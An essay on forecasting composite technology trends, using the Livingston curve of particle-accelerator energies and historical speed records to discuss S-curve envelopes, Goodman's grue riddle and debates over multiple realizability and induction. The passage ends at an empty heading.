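# Forecasting from technology trends whose segments come from different mechanisms

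## Trends that span several technologies, and what it takes to project them

A composite trend is a trend in one measure whose successive stretches come from different mechanisms. An early and well-documented example is the record energy of particle accelerators, which drive charged particles such as electrons and protons to high speed so that physicists can study their collisions. Physicists measure this energy in electronvolts (eV), one electronvolt being the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt. In 1930 the best accelerators reached about 100,000 eV. *High Energy Colliders*, by Palmer and Gallardo, calculates that by 1988 the Tevatron, a ring near Chicago, had reached the equivalent of 10¹⁵ eV, ten billion times as much. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, the records lie close to a straight line, which physicists call the Livingston curve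 after M. Stanley Livingston, who built the first cyclotron. In a 1962 book, he and J. P. Blewett put the growth at tenfold every six years, as quoted in beamjockey's *A New Dot on the Livingston Curve*.

The points on that line come from several kinds of machine. *Accelerators and Detectors* (Panofsky and Breidenbach, 1998) describes the machines and what limited each one. Electrostatic machines push a particle once across a large voltage, and they reach their limit at about 10 million eV. The cyclotron gets past this by pushing the particle many times with a modest voltage as it spirals outward in a magnetic field. The pushes have to keep time with the orbits, but as the particle nears the speed of light, its orbits slow and the timing fails. In the mid-1940s Edwin McMillan and Vladimir Veksler independently found a way to keep the particles in step with the accelerating voltage, which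 led to the synchrotron. A new method of focusing the beam then allowed much smaller magnet openings, which made much higher energies affordable. Later advances included colliders, which aim two beams at each other instead of one beam at a fixed target, and superconducting magnets.

Projecting a trend across several technologies requires a reason to expect that the next machine, which may work on a principle nobody has yet found, will continue the trend. Physicists have been ambivalent about this, sometimes within a single paper. In *New Particle Acceleration Techniques* (January 1988), Sessler called the growth in his chart "inexorable" in the caption, but concluded in the text only that physicists would need new techniques to stay anywhere near the curve. In the caption, he took for granted that somebody would meet this condition.

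### One S-curve after another

Call the stretch of a composite trend that one mechanism produces a segment. Forecasters usually draw a segment as an S-curve: growth that starts slowly, speeds up and levels off at a ceiling. *Beyond S-curves* (2022) calls the phases introduction, growth and maturity. One of the two formulas that forecasters use most, according to the review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), is the logistic:

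Y(t) = L / (1 + a·e^(−bt))

Here Y is performance at time t, L is the ceiling, b sets how steep the curve is and a places it in time. The growth rate is b·(1 − Y/L), so it is still 95 percent of its starting value when performance is at a twentieth of the ceiling, and falls to half when performance reaches half the ceiling. The early points alone therefore look very close to an exponential with no ceiling.

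When a technology's improvement slows, another technology, called its successor, may overtake it. A transition is the replacement of one segment's mechanism by the next. The envelope is the curve of the best performance available at each date from any technology. The inventor Ray Kurzweil generalizes this picture to technology as a whole, and *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes his version as a "cascade of S-curves".

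Suppose each technology in an envelope has a ceiling r times the last one's, and a transition comes every T years. After n transitions, which take nT years, the record is rⁿ times its starting value. So after t years the record has grown by a factor of r^(t/T), or e^(t·ln(r)/T). The envelope therefore grows at a rate of ln(r)/T a year, and its doubling time is T·ln(2)/ln(r).

If r = 10 and T = 10 years, the growth rate is 0.23 a year and the doubling time is about 3 years. If the next transition takes 20 years instead of 10, the growth rate halves during that transition and the doubling time becomes about 6 years. By the end of it, the record has risen tenfold instead of the hundredfold projected by the old line. Even if every later transition takes 10 years, the envelope only recovers its old slope and stays a factor of ten below the old line.

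The result depends only on r and T, not on the steepness b of the individual S-curves, provided each technology gets close to its ceiling before the next takes over. Both are properties of the sequence of inventions, not of any one mechanism. A forecaster in 1940 who knew exactly how cyclotrons work could not have worked out from that when the synchrotron would arrive or how high its ceiling would be. It also follows that a chart of this kind holds much less evidence than its number of points suggests. If dozens of points fall into six segments, the chart records five transitions, and a forecast of the next one is based on only those five cases.

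The worked example resembles what happened to colliders. Shiltsev and Zimmermann (2020), in *Modern and Future Colliders*, find that collision energy rose on average tenfold a decade until the early 1990s, the slope given by r = 10 and T = 10. Growth then slowed. The Tevatron, which began colliding beams in 1987, reached about 2 trillion eV (2 TeV). The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, which started in 2009, was built for 14 TeV, and *Ultimate Colliders* (2023) still lists it as the record holder. A sevenfold rise in 22 years means a doubling time of about eight years. *Ultimate Limits of Future Colliders* (2022) describes a "noticeable slow-down" over the past couple of decades.

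That gap resulted from a budget decision, not from physics. The United States had begun building the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC), a 40 TeV machine in Texas, but cancelled it in 1993. The SSC was the same kind of machine as the LHC, with two rings of superconducting magnets and protons circulating in opposite directions. Palmer and Gallardo remark that the SSC, if finished on schedule, would have come a decade too early for the Livingston line, which would have put the envelope above the old line instead of below it.

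This suggests where to look for whatever kept r and T steady during the good decades. A common cause is a process that acts on every segment and could explain why the trend survives a change of mechanism. Spending is an obvious candidate. Palmer and Gallardo count a total gain of a million million from the first machines to the LHC. They attribute a factor of a million to new ideas and another factor of a million to spending, which rose from a few thousand dollars for an early machine to a few billion for the LHC. Spending cannot rise that much again, because another millionfold increase would put the price of one machine at several thousand trillion dollars, many times what the world economy produces in a year. Ekers (2010), in *Big and Small*, explains how spending grew so far using an account from the historian of science Derek de Solla Price. Research moved from individuals to institutes,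 then to national facilities, then to international ones, and each move lifted a limit on resources. There is no obvious next move after international facilities. A common cause can have its own limit, and a forecaster who relies on one has to ask how close that limit is.

Still, a good argument for projecting the envelope is that forecasts tied to known mechanisms also have a poor record. Panofsky (1983), in *From Accelerators to Storage Rings to ?*, recounts that the physicist Luis Alvarez proposed building a linear proton accelerator near the end of the Second World War. The cost of a cyclotron rose with the cube of its energy, while the cost of a linear machine rose only in proportion, so Alvarez concluded that all proton accelerators would eventually be linear. His reasoning was sound for existing designs, but the designers of circular machines then invented the methods of timing and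 focusing described above, and the cost law he had relied on stopped applying. Panofsky concludes that anyone arguing from scaling laws assumes there will be no new basic inventions. A forecaster who considers only existing mechanisms is therefore also predicting that T is about to become very long.

An industry's need for a successor technology is not evidence that one will come. Florio, Bastianin and Castelnovo (2018), in *The socio-economic impact of a breakthrough in the particle accelerators' technology*, find signs that the accelerator industry is approaching maturity. They then call a breakthrough "likely at this stage", arguing that only a breakthrough could keep the industry from levelling off. Ekers reports that Price listed three possible outcomes when exponential growth in a field reaches a ceiling, and the envelope continues only in the last: progress becomes chaotic, the field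 dies out, or a change of technology or organization starts a new period of growth.

### Goodman's riddle

Projecting these trends raises an old problem about induction, the step from observed cases to unobserved ones. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed it as the "new riddle of induction", asking why some generalizations gain support from their instances and others do not. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity is a reason to expect the next piece to conduct, but finding that one man in a room is a third son is no reason to expect that the next man will be. A generalization is projectable if its observed instances give reason to expect the next instance to fit.

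His example is an invented word, "grue". Under the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future time t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. No stone has to change colour at t, because the date only separates things examined before it from things that were not.

Suppose a gemologist has examined many emeralds, all before t, and found them all green. They are also all grue, because each was examined before t and is green. Her observations therefore support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. Yet the two hypotheses conflict about the first emerald examined after t, which will be green if all emeralds are green and blue if all emeralds are grue. Nobody believes it will be blue, but her observations don't explain our confidence.

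Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" does not by itself make it a bad word, because which words need a date depends on which words one starts with. Suppose "bleen" means blue if examined before t, and otherwise green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would have to define "green" as grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen. The two vocabularies are symmetrical, since defining either one in terms of the other requires a date.

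Goodman's own solution is based on the history of our predictions. People have projected hypotheses that use "green" many times and have hardly ever projected ones that use "grue", so "green" is what Goodman calls better entrenched. When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well but conflict, the one with the better entrenched word overrides the other. A hypothesis is projectable if it has support, has no counterexamples, still has unexamined cases to cover, and overrides every conflicting hypothesis.

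The main objection is that this makes sound prediction depend on linguistic habit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, projectability becomes a matter of the language we use and have used to describe the world. Goodman accepted this consequence, but most others find it hard to see why the color of emeralds should depend on which words our ancestors liked. The theory also describes which predictions people habitually make without explaining why those predictions come true. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that the theory does not adequately solve the riddle.

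A technology forecaster can use entrenchment to reject "grue", which nobody uses, but not to choose between "growth will continue at this exponential rate" and "growth will follow an S-curve and level off", because forecasters have used both for a long time. Goodman classed two conflicting hypotheses as nonprojectible when both have support and neither overrides the other. That seems right when the forecaster has only the data points. To choose between the hypotheses, the forecaster has to know something about what produced those points.

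The same difficulty turns up wherever anyone fits a curve. A separate entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats "grue" as one instance of a general fact, that a finite body of data never singles out one hypothesis. The demonstration takes a line. If a curve f(t) passes through data points at times t₁, t₂ and so on up to tₙ, then so does

f(t) + c·(t − t₁)(t − t₂)…(t − tₙ)

for any number c at all, because the added product is zero at every one of those times. After the last data point the curves separate, and a suitable c will take the forecast anywhere one likes.

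Even plausible curves can diverge when projected forward. Florio and colleagues fitted logistic curves to the number of accelerators in the world (not their energy), using data from 1968 to 2014. The data did not determine the ceiling, so they assumed four different ones. If the 42,200 machines in use in 2014 amounted to 60 percent of eventual demand, the ceiling is about 70,000 and the market reaches 95 percent of it in 2046. If they amounted to 90 percent, the ceiling is about 47,000 and the date is 2032. The 60 percent curve fitted the past best. When the researchers held back the years from 2007 and predicted them from the earlier data, its average error was 12 percent, against 16 percent for an exponential with no ceiling. This is some evidence for a ceiling, but a difference of four percentage points over eight years is weak support for a forecast to 2046. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief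 exploration of S-curves*, finds that the standard ways of estimating such curves are also biased.

### Is "the best machine at each date" like "grue"?

The Livingston curve tracks whichever particle accelerator held the record at the time: an electrostatic generator in one decade, a synchrotron in another, a collider after that. Because it covers a different technology in each period, it resembles Goodman's invented predicate "grue", so we need to ask whether the curve is equally artificial.

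The measure itself, "the highest energy that any accelerator has reached", refers to no particular date or technology. It applies in the same way to a machine from 1932 and one from 2032, and no one designed it to give a particular answer about the future.

The quantity plotted on the chart changed over time. Livingston plotted the energy of the beam. When a beam hits a fixed target, most of that energy goes into carrying the debris forward, and the energy available in the collision grows only as the square root of the beam energy. When two beams meet head-on, all of their energy is available. After colliders arrived in the 1960s, the people who kept the chart up to date began to plot an "equivalent" energy for them, the beam energy that a fixed-target machine would need to produce the same collision. CERN's first proton collider, which opened in 1971, had beams of 31 billion eV but is plotted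 at about 2,100 billion eV. The LHC's beams carry about 7 × 10¹² eV each, but it is plotted at 10¹⁷ eV, more than ten thousand times higher.

For every machine before the first collider, beam energy and equivalent energy are the same number. A physicist in 1960 could have projected either one from the same evidence, but the two diverged when colliders arrived. This is a real case of Goodman's riddle. There is a good physical reason for charting equivalent energy. Panofsky and Breidenbach point out that collision energy, rather than beam energy, determines which particles a collision can create, both in colliders and in earlier machines. That reason would hold whether or not the new points fell on the line. Still, the chart-makers changed the measure after colliders had appeared, and the change is a large part of why the line stayed straight. Published slopes vary with such choices. Panofsky,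 writing in 1980, had collision energies rising tenfold every seven years, while Shiltsev and Zimmermann have them rising tenfold every ten years.

How technologies are chosen for the series is a more serious worry. An envelope drawn in retrospect includes the technologies that took the lead and omits the candidates that failed. In 1988 Sessler described four novel acceleration schemes, two that used plasmas and two that used new kinds of metal structure. None of the 31 colliders that Shiltsev and Zimmermann list as having operated by 2019 relies on any of them. If a technology enters the series only after it has continued the trend, every successor in the series will have continued the trend, and the fit is no more informative than the greenness of emeralds picked for being green. Used this way, "the next technology in the series" does come close to "grue", because what it applies to depends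 on what has happened by the date the chart is drawn.

The same filter applies to whole fields. Ekers draws what he calls a rather simplified conclusion that any field which failed to keep growing exponentially has by now died out, so all the active ones are still growing. In composite trends collected from thriving fields, successor technologies will therefore nearly always have arrived on time. This matters for every forecast that takes its odds from a reference class, the set of past cases a forecaster chooses for comparison.

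Each of the trends that follow can be tested by asking whether the forecaster fixed its selection rule, which decides what technologies and data points enter the series, before the successor technology appeared. If so, the successor could have landed off the line, and its landing on the line is some evidence for the trend. If not, the chart-maker's choices may account for some or all of the fit. Passing the test rules out hindsight as the source of the trend, but the forecaster still needs a common cause or some other reason to expect the trend to continue.

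Two forecasts about accelerators were made before the outcome was known, and they fared differently. Palmer and Gallardo extended the Livingston line for proton machines and expected the LHC to land almost exactly on it in 2005. The LHC started in 2009, so the forecast was fairly close. But CERN was already building the LHC when they wrote, and it is a larger and colder version of the Tevatron's technology, so they were forecasting a construction schedule much more than an unknown successor.

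The harder case in Panofsky's 1983 paper is colliders for electrons and their antiparticles, positrons. Their energy had also grown exponentially, but he noted that a single technology, the storage ring, had produced all of that growth. His chart extends the trend to 2.6 TeV in 2000. Storage rings could not reach that energy at any reasonable price, because an electron on a circular path radiates energy at a rate that rises with the fourth power of its energy. Physicists had already identified the successor, a pair of linear accelerators aimed at each other, and Sessler reported in 1988 that four laboratories were working on techniques to let them build such machines at the TeV scale early in the 1990s. None of them did, and the highest-energy electron collider of 2000, a storage ring 27 kilometres around, reached 0.21 TeV, a twelfth of the projected energy.

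## Jade and pain: can one generalization cover different mechanisms?

The accelerators on the Livingston curve have little in common except that each held the energy record in its day. Philosophers of science have argued for more than fifty years over whether such a grouping can support predictions, though mostly about minds rather than machines. They call a kind multiply realizable if it can take many physical forms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the standard example, pain, which could be a brain state in a mammal, an electronic state in a suitably programmed computer and a state of green slime in an extraterrestrial. The question is whether a discovery about pain in humans gives any reason to expect the same of pain in slime.

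### Jadeite and nephrite

In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, Jaegwon Kim (1992) used jade to argue that evidence about one mechanism does not support a generalization that also covers another. Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures, though people once thought it was one. Suppose collectors have recorded millions of pieces of jade, all green, so "jade is green" seems well established. They then discover that every piece was jadeite. Because "jade is green" combines a generalization about jadeite with one about nephrite, their records are excellent evidence for the first and no evidence for the second.

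Kim's point is that "jade is green" is not projectable, even if it is true. If natural law makes both jadeite and nephrite green, then any piece of jade is bound to be green, but finding green jadeite still gives no reason to expect green nephrite.

He backs this up with a general argument about categories of the form "F or H". Ned Block's *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* (1996) restates it with a medical example. Suppose 50,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis have taken ibuprofen, and it has helped all of them. That supports "ibuprofen helps people with arthritis". Everyone with arthritis also belongs to the category "people with arthritis or lupus". If that category were projectable, the same 50,000 cases would support "ibuprofen helps people with arthritis or lupus". This implies that ibuprofen helps people with lupus, and whatever a well-supported statement implies must have some support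 too. So there would be evidence about lupus although nobody had examined a lupus patient. The same reasoning would work for any disease, so a category that joins two unrelated things with "or" can't be projectable.

One could object that almost any kind can be described with an "or". Every emerald is either African or non-African, and that is no reason to stop projecting "all emeralds are green". Kim replies that the "or" is harmless in itself and causes trouble only when the things it joins are too unlike. African emeralds resemble other emeralds in the way that matters for the inference, but jadeite does not resemble nephrite in that way.

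This reply is reasonable, but it rests on knowledge of gemstones and no longer on logic. Kim describes the likeness among emeralds as "what we believe". In a footnote he suggests calling two kinds unlike when joining them doesn't make a kind, but nobody could use that definition to find out whether a doubtful category is projectable. To decide whether "synchrotron or collider" is more like emeralds or more like jade, one has to look at the machines. A proton synchrotron and a proton collider both guide protons round a ring of magnets and use the same methods of timing and focusing, so much of what physicists learn from one carries over to the other. Much less carries over from an electrostatic generator, which has no ring. The number of segments in a chart therefore depends partly on a judgment about which differences between machines matter.

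Kim's real target was psychology. Suppose psychologists have thoroughly confirmed that sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious. Most people in the debate accept that psychological regularities hold because of the physical mechanisms underneath them. Kim thinks that anyone who accepts this should not expect the generalization to hold for Martians, whose minds run on entirely different physical machinery. Random pain makes humans anxious because of the wiring of human brains, so the human evidence is no guide to Martians. He concludes that there can be a science of human pain and a science of reptilian pain, but no science of pain as such, just as there is no theory of jade beyond the theories of jadeite and nephrite. He grants that brains also differ from person to person, and that a single human psychology is possible only because those differences happen to be small.

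He also argues that scientists sort things into kinds by what they can cause, and that a particular pain can cause only what its physical basis can cause. Otherwise new causal powers would appear at the higher level with no physical explanation. Pains with different physical bases therefore belong to different kinds. By the same reasoning, a technology trend isn't a force, since a line on a chart can't raise the energy of an accelerator. If successive segments fall on the line, the explanation is some process in the world, luck, or the way someone drew the chart.

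If technologies are like jade, the Livingston curve is a series of half a dozen separate growth curves, and a forecaster can learn nothing about the next one by studying all the earlier ones.

### Money, eyes and pens

Kim was arguing against a view that Jerry Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974) had made popular. The special sciences are all the sciences other than physics, and many philosophers had expected each of them to reduce to physics. Millikan's *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* (1999) illustrates the simplest sort of reduction with the cooks' rule that baking soda bubbles when mixed with something sour. Chemists explain the rule by identifying baking soda with sodium bicarbonate, sourness with hydrogen ions, and the gas in the bubbles with carbon dioxide, so each term in the rule matches one term in chemistry.

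Fodor's counterexample is Gresham's law in economics, the rule that bad money drives out good. People have paid with strings of wampum (shell beads), with dollar bills and by signing cheques, and a physical description that covered every payment would be a long list of unrelated items. An economist who insisted on a separate law for each physical form of money would have no general law. Fodor accepts that laws like Gresham's will have exceptions, because the physical properties of some form of money will occasionally make the economic law fail even though no law of physics is broken. He thinks the generalization is worth having despite these exceptions. By the same reasoning, one late transition would not show that a composite trend was meaningless.

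Fodor argued that physically different things can obey one law because any two things have countless properties in common, some of which may support generalizations. This shows that a shared law is possible, but gives no reason to expect one in any particular case. Kim pressed this point, arguing that if pain always goes together with a mixed list of physical states, and the list is too mixed to project from observed cases to new ones, then pain should be too mixed as well. In a later response to Kim, Fodor asked why there is anything except physics and admitted that he did not know the answer. Loewer (2009) takes its title, *Why is there anything except physics?*, from that response.

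Gresham's law applies to both wampum and banknotes because the people who spend them have the same motives. Given the choice, they pay with the money they trust less and keep the rest. This cause is external to the money, so it doesn't matter what the money consists of.

Block looks for a general answer of this kind. He accepts the argument against completely mixed categories but thinks that few real categories are completely mixed. His reason is what he calls the Disney Principle, that the laws of nature limit how something that does a given job can be built. Teacups think and talk in Walt Disney's films, but in the real world anything that thinks needs far more structure than a teacup has. Similarly, an eye has to carry light to a sensitive surface without destroying the information in it, and only some materials are transparent enough to do this. Things that do the same difficult job will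 therefore have other features in common.

Selection, learning and design also lead different mechanisms to produce similar results. Eyes have evolved more than once. Children learn fractions in different ways and end up with much the same understanding. Designers have made pens from many materials and on several principles, but none dissolves in ink. Block does not expect these processes alone to produce much similarity, and remarks that there are "no deep scientific laws of pens". Almost anything that writes will do as a pen, so pens need not have much else in common. He expects deeper similarities where selection or design must work within narrow physical limits.

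Two of Block's examples show that whether a generalization extends to a different kind of creature depends heavily on the property. The first comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who studied how a response to one stimulus spreads to similar ones. For colours in pigeons and Morse code in people, the probability of the response fell off roughly exponentially with distance in an abstract space of similarity. Shepard also showed that, given some simple assumptions about a creature's needs and surroundings, a good engineer would build this curve into it. Block would expect the same curve in the next evolved animal, and even in a general-purpose artificial creature. The second example is an odd complaint among American pilots in the Second World War. Their sinuses expanded in unpressurized planes, and some felt pains that dentists connected with earlier dental work done without a local anaesthetic.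 Evolution can hardly have favoured this, since the conditions for it were so rare before aircraft. It probably comes from a peculiarity of human nerves, so Block sees little reason to expect it in a creature built differently.

So for Block, projectability is a matter of degree and depends on the property being projected. He softens the verdict on jade. A million green pieces of jadeite give some reason to expect green nephrite, because both minerals count as jade largely because of their looks, but very little reason to expect the two to share any deep chemical property. He says nobody knows how strong the limits set by physical law are for minds, so nobody knows how far Kim is wrong.

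Block also warns against inventing explanations from selection, because with a little imagination one can find a reason for almost any trait and for its opposite. For example, selection might favor pain that grabs an animal's attention, because an animal that attends to an injury is more likely to do something about it. But a person with a sprained ankle and a bear behind her would do better to think about escaping, so one could also argue that selection favors the opposite. Explanations of technology trends have the same problem. Anyone can cite competition or human ingenuity as the cause of a steady exponential, and could have cited them just as easily if growth had slowed.

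### What selection leaves open

Marion Godman (2014), in *The Special Science Dilemma and How Culture Solves It*, sets out the problem as three claims that cannot all be true:

- Some categories in the special sciences are projectable and also have many physical forms.
- A category is projectable only if a single physical kind underlies it.
- A category has many physical forms only if several different physical kinds underlie it.

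Anyone who sides with Fodor has to reject the claim that projectability needs a single physical kind, and then find another explanation for why the category is projectable. Godman reads Block and the philosopher David Papineau as offering selection as that explanation. In Papineau's example, bodily damage causes pain, and pain causes the animal to avoid the source of the damage. This holds across species with different nervous systems because natural selection favoured any mechanism that led animals to avoid the source of damage.

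Godman objects that selection supports projecting only the selected function. On this account, a mechanism counts as a pain mechanism just because it evolved to turn damage into avoidance, and knowing this doesn't justify expecting any further similarity between the octopus's mechanism and ours. She cites the philosopher Mark Couch, who similarly argued that vision scientists learn almost nothing from the fact that all eyes respond to light. Scientists want categories like Mill's example of horses, which share countless properties beyond those we use to recognize them. White horses, by contrast, have only their whiteness in common beyond what all horses share.

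This works well against Papineau and less well against Block, who had already conceded that selection alone produces only superficial similarities. Block expected the deeper ones to come from physical law, but he could not say how strong its limits are. In practice, then, Godman's restriction holds until somebody shows, for a particular case, that physical limits force more similarity than the job requires. The restriction also matters less to a forecaster than to a scientist, who wants a category that supports many generalizations. A forecaster often needs only one, and it may concern the thing people selected for.

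Godman finds a richer basis for generalization in common descent. A moth's wing is a good guide to the wings of other moths, because they inherited theirs from a common ancestor, but a poor guide to an eagle's, which evolved separately. Common descent becomes a weaker basis as mechanisms change. In most four-limbed animals the digits separate because the tissue between them dies, but in salamanders they separate by growing at different rates, and a salamander's limb now shares few features with a duck's. She thinks traditions and ideologies are a better basis, because people can pass on the same content in speech, texts, gestures or objects.

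Technologies also have descent. The Large Hadron Collider steers its beams with superconducting magnets, as the Tevatron did, and engineers pass on know-how from one project to the next. This gives a forecaster some reason to treat transitions differently, because a successor that the same laboratories build from familiar parts will probably share more with earlier machines than one that arrives from another field. A plasma accelerator would inherit the physicists' goals and detectors, but not the metal structures that have accelerated particles so far.

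### Facts that license an inference

John Norton's *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003) explains why the form of an inference cannot settle such disputes. Some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all bismuth does. Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all wax does. The two inferences have the same form, but chemists routinely rely on the first and would not trust the second, because of what they know about the materials. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. Norton calls a fact that licenses an inference in this way its material postulate. He holds that every sound induction has one, that each postulate applies only within some domain, and that the facts also determine how strong the inference is. There are exceptions even among elements, since sulphur has several forms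 with different melting points. On this account, the case against "grue" would rest on mineralogy rather than on the history of the word.

If Norton is right, Kim and Block disagree less about logic than about the factual question of how much different minds have in common, and how much the cases share may differ for jade, pain and accelerators. Daniel Steel (2005), replying to Norton in *The Facts of the Matter*, objects that the main controversies about induction depend on normative judgments about its proper standards and aims. Two forecasters could agree on every fact about accelerators and still disagree about whether five transitions are enough to forecast a sixth.

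Norton also applies his account to arguments for a common cause. Early in the twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin showed that about a dozen ways of measuring Avogadro's number, which gives the size of atoms, produced roughly the same value. This would have been an astonishing coincidence if there were no atoms. The best argument for projecting a composite trend is similar. It would be astonishing if cyclotrons, synchrotrons and colliders all fell near one line without a common process behind them. But agreement is more astonishing when the results could easily have disagreed. Perrin's methods could have given a dozen different numbers. The Livingston curve had much less room for disagreement because of how chart-makers chose its machines and its measure, so its straightness is weaker evidence of a common cause.

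### What a common cause has to do

Block's medical example shows how a common cause supports a projection, though he didn't intend it to. He picked lupus as an arbitrary second disease, but doctors do give ibuprofen to people with lupus for joint pain. Lupus inflames the joints, as rheumatoid arthritis does, and ibuprofen reduces inflammation. Someone who knows this has good reason to extend the arthritis result to joint pain in lupus, but not to the kidney damage lupus can also cause, which ibuprofen doesn't treat.

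To project a composite trend to an unknown successor, a forecaster needs the counterpart of inflammation, which is a cause that acted on every segment so far and will still act on the next. That cause supports projecting only the measure it acts on. For accelerators, physicists' demand for collision energy is a reasonable candidate, because they wanted it from every type of machine, before and after colliders arrived. Equivalent energy is a way of expressing collision energy, so beam energy was the wrong quantity to project even in 1960. The machines also grew in size for decades, but no physicist wanted size for its own sake. Physicists would welcome a successor that reached the same energy in a shorter tunnel, even though it would break the trend in size.

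In one respect a composite trend is better evidence than the collectors' records of jade. All their samples came from one mineral, whereas the Livingston curve has already passed through several mechanisms. If jade were six minerals and the first five had all turned out green, it would be reasonable to lean towards green for the sixth. Laplace's rule of succession puts a number on how far to lean. Someone who starts out with no idea how often a process succeeds, and then sees s successes in n trials, should give the next trial a probability of

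(s + 1) / (n + 2)

After five successes in five transitions, the rule gives 6/7, or 86 percent. If the chart leaves out two occasions when a successor was due but failed to arrive, the record is five in seven and the figure falls to 67 percent. The rule also assumes that the next transition comes from the same process as the earlier ones. Kim's argument gives a reason to doubt that assumption, which in Norton's terms needs its own material postulate.

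The analogy with jade is weakest for rates. A single piece of jade can be green, but a trend describes how fast a record changes over time, and no single accelerator has such a rate. The rate depends on how much higher each new ceiling is than the last and how long each transition takes, which are both relations between machines. Selection for a function determines neither. It explains why eyes see, but not how many generations it takes for their sharpness to double. Similarly, the demand for higher energies explains why physicists keep trying to break the record, but not how fast the record rises. Each new record-holder beats the previous one by definition, just as all eyes respond to light, so knowing this adds little.

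To fix a rate of growth, a common cause needs a pace of its own. Spending has one. Palmer and Gallardo's estimate, a millionfold gain from spending and another millionfold from new ideas, makes the two equally important on a logarithmic scale:

g = g(spending) + g(ideas)

Here g is the growth rate of equivalent energy. A trillionfold rise between 1930 and 2009 means g = 0.35 a year and a doubling time of about two years. If budgets had stayed flat and ideas had come at the same pace, g would have been half as large and the doubling time about four years. This calculation probably gives ideas too much credit, since money also pays for the people who have them. Still, somebody could check this forecast against a budget, and the demand for energy alone yields no comparable forecast. The half of the growth that came from ideas remains unexplained, because budgets don't determine how often someone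 will invent something like the synchrotron.

Physical limits can also make a trend forecast wrong. Block used them to explain why different mechanisms turn out alike, and mechanisms can be alike in sharing a ceiling. Electron storage rings, for example, all face the same limit from radiation. Physicists wanted much higher energies and had already chosen a successor, yet the record in 2000 fell far short of the old trend, which suggests that demand alone is weak evidence for a rate of progress.

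## The speed of travel

Speed was forecasters' favourite composite trend in the 1950s and 1960s. Horses, trains, propeller aircraft, jets and rockets had all held the speed record, and for a few years, extending the curve through their records gave better predictions of space flight than most experts made. The record for crewed vehicles has hardly moved since 1969.

The US Air Force was using the curve by 1953, if "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative", a 1961 article by the rocket engineer G. Harry Stine, is accurate. An excerpt posted online in 2011 as *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* describes members of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research drawing the curve to convince people that space flight was coming. They predicted that a vehicle would reach orbital velocity (about 28,000 km/h) late in 1957 and escape velocity (about 40,000 km/h) shortly afterwards. Sputnik went into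 orbit on 4 October 1957, and the Soviet probe Luna 1 escaped the Earth's gravity in January 1959.

Stine was writing after both events, so his account is weaker evidence than a forecast published in 1953 would be, though he worked closely with a former chief of that office. The forecast was also easier than it sounds, because the successor it relied on, the rocket, already existed. A German V-2 had reached about 5,700 km/h in 1944. A missile that can cross an ocean needs nearly the speed of a satellite, and both superpowers wanted such missiles. The forecast was mostly about timing, like the one that placed the Large Hadron Collider on the Livingston line.

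Even so, most experts did worse. The editor's introduction to Stine's excerpt collects several timetables from the years around Sputnik:

| Forecast | First person in orbit or space | Space station | First person on the Moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. M. Levitt, planetarium director, soon after Sputnik | 1968 | 1980 | about 2000 |
| *Look* magazine, start of 1958 | 1970–1980 | no date | 1990s |
| Stine, about the same time | 1967 | 1970 | no date |
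| *Look* magazine, January 1960 | by end of 1961 | 1970 | 1967–1969 |
| What happened | April 1961 | April 1971 | July 1969 |

*Look* based both of its timetables on pooled expert opinion. In 1958 the experts predicted the first person in orbit 9 to 19 years too late and the first person on the Moon more than 20 years too late. In 1960 they were almost exactly right about both, because both superpowers by then had crewed programmes under way and anyone could ask how far along they were. The curve was therefore most useful before those programmes began.

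### Infinite speed by 1982

Stine's own curve begins with a person walking at 6 km/h in 30,000 BC and continues with a horse at 48 km/h. Train speeds rise from 16 km/h in 1830 to 206 km/h in 1905. Aircraft speeds rise from 48 km/h in 1903 to about 800 km/h in the late 1930s, then reach the speed of sound (Mach 1) in 1947 and Mach 2 in 1952. He noticed that the speed of each kind of vehicle rose quickly and then levelled off, and that every new jump came from a device based on a new concept.

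Some of these points are rough. He has ships reaching 64 km/h by 1800, far faster than any sailing ship of that time. The aircraft that first reached Mach 1 and Mach 2 were rocket planes that a bomber carried up and released, so they belong as much to the rocket's segment as to the aeroplane's. Jets did not pass Mach 1 in level flight until 1953.

Stine's curve bent upward even on a logarithmic scale, where an exponential is a straight line, because its doubling times were getting shorter. According to the magazine Black Gate, the novelist Robert Heinlein had similarly argued in 1952 that the curve of human achievement, including transport, would keep steepening. Stine went further and gave a date. He wrote that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982", and he worried that this was too cautious.

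A simple formula shows how a curve can reach infinity on a particular date:

v(t) = C / (1982 − t)^k

Here v is speed, t is the year, and C and k are constants. If the curve passes through Mach 1 in 1947 and orbital speed in 1961, k is about 6.4. The curve then gives about 600,000 km/h for 1969, when the crew of Apollo 10 reached 39,900 km/h, and it passes the speed of light around 1978. Relativity had ruled that out since 1905, so a forecaster could have rejected this curve without waiting for the data.

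Stine admitted that he had no idea what would propel such a vehicle, but he took the curve as evidence that a major scientific breakthrough was coming within twenty years, and probably within a few. That inference needs its own justification when the trend is composite, yet he treated it as part of reading the chart. In a post headed *STINE*, Damien Broderick (1997) objects that the curves merely linked "four or five quite disparate historical trajectories". He also objects to the energy required. By the standard formula, a 100-tonne ship at 99.99 percent of light speed carries as much energy as 150 million megatons of TNT (Broderick's own figure is higher). Stine supported his speed forecast with an energy curve that gave each person the output of the Sun by 1981, but that extrapolation had the same weakness.

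He does not seem to have changed his mind. When Broderick asked him about the article decades later, he replied that science fiction was still too conservative, according to Broderick's earlier post, *Re: PREDICTION* (1996).

### Envelope forecasting

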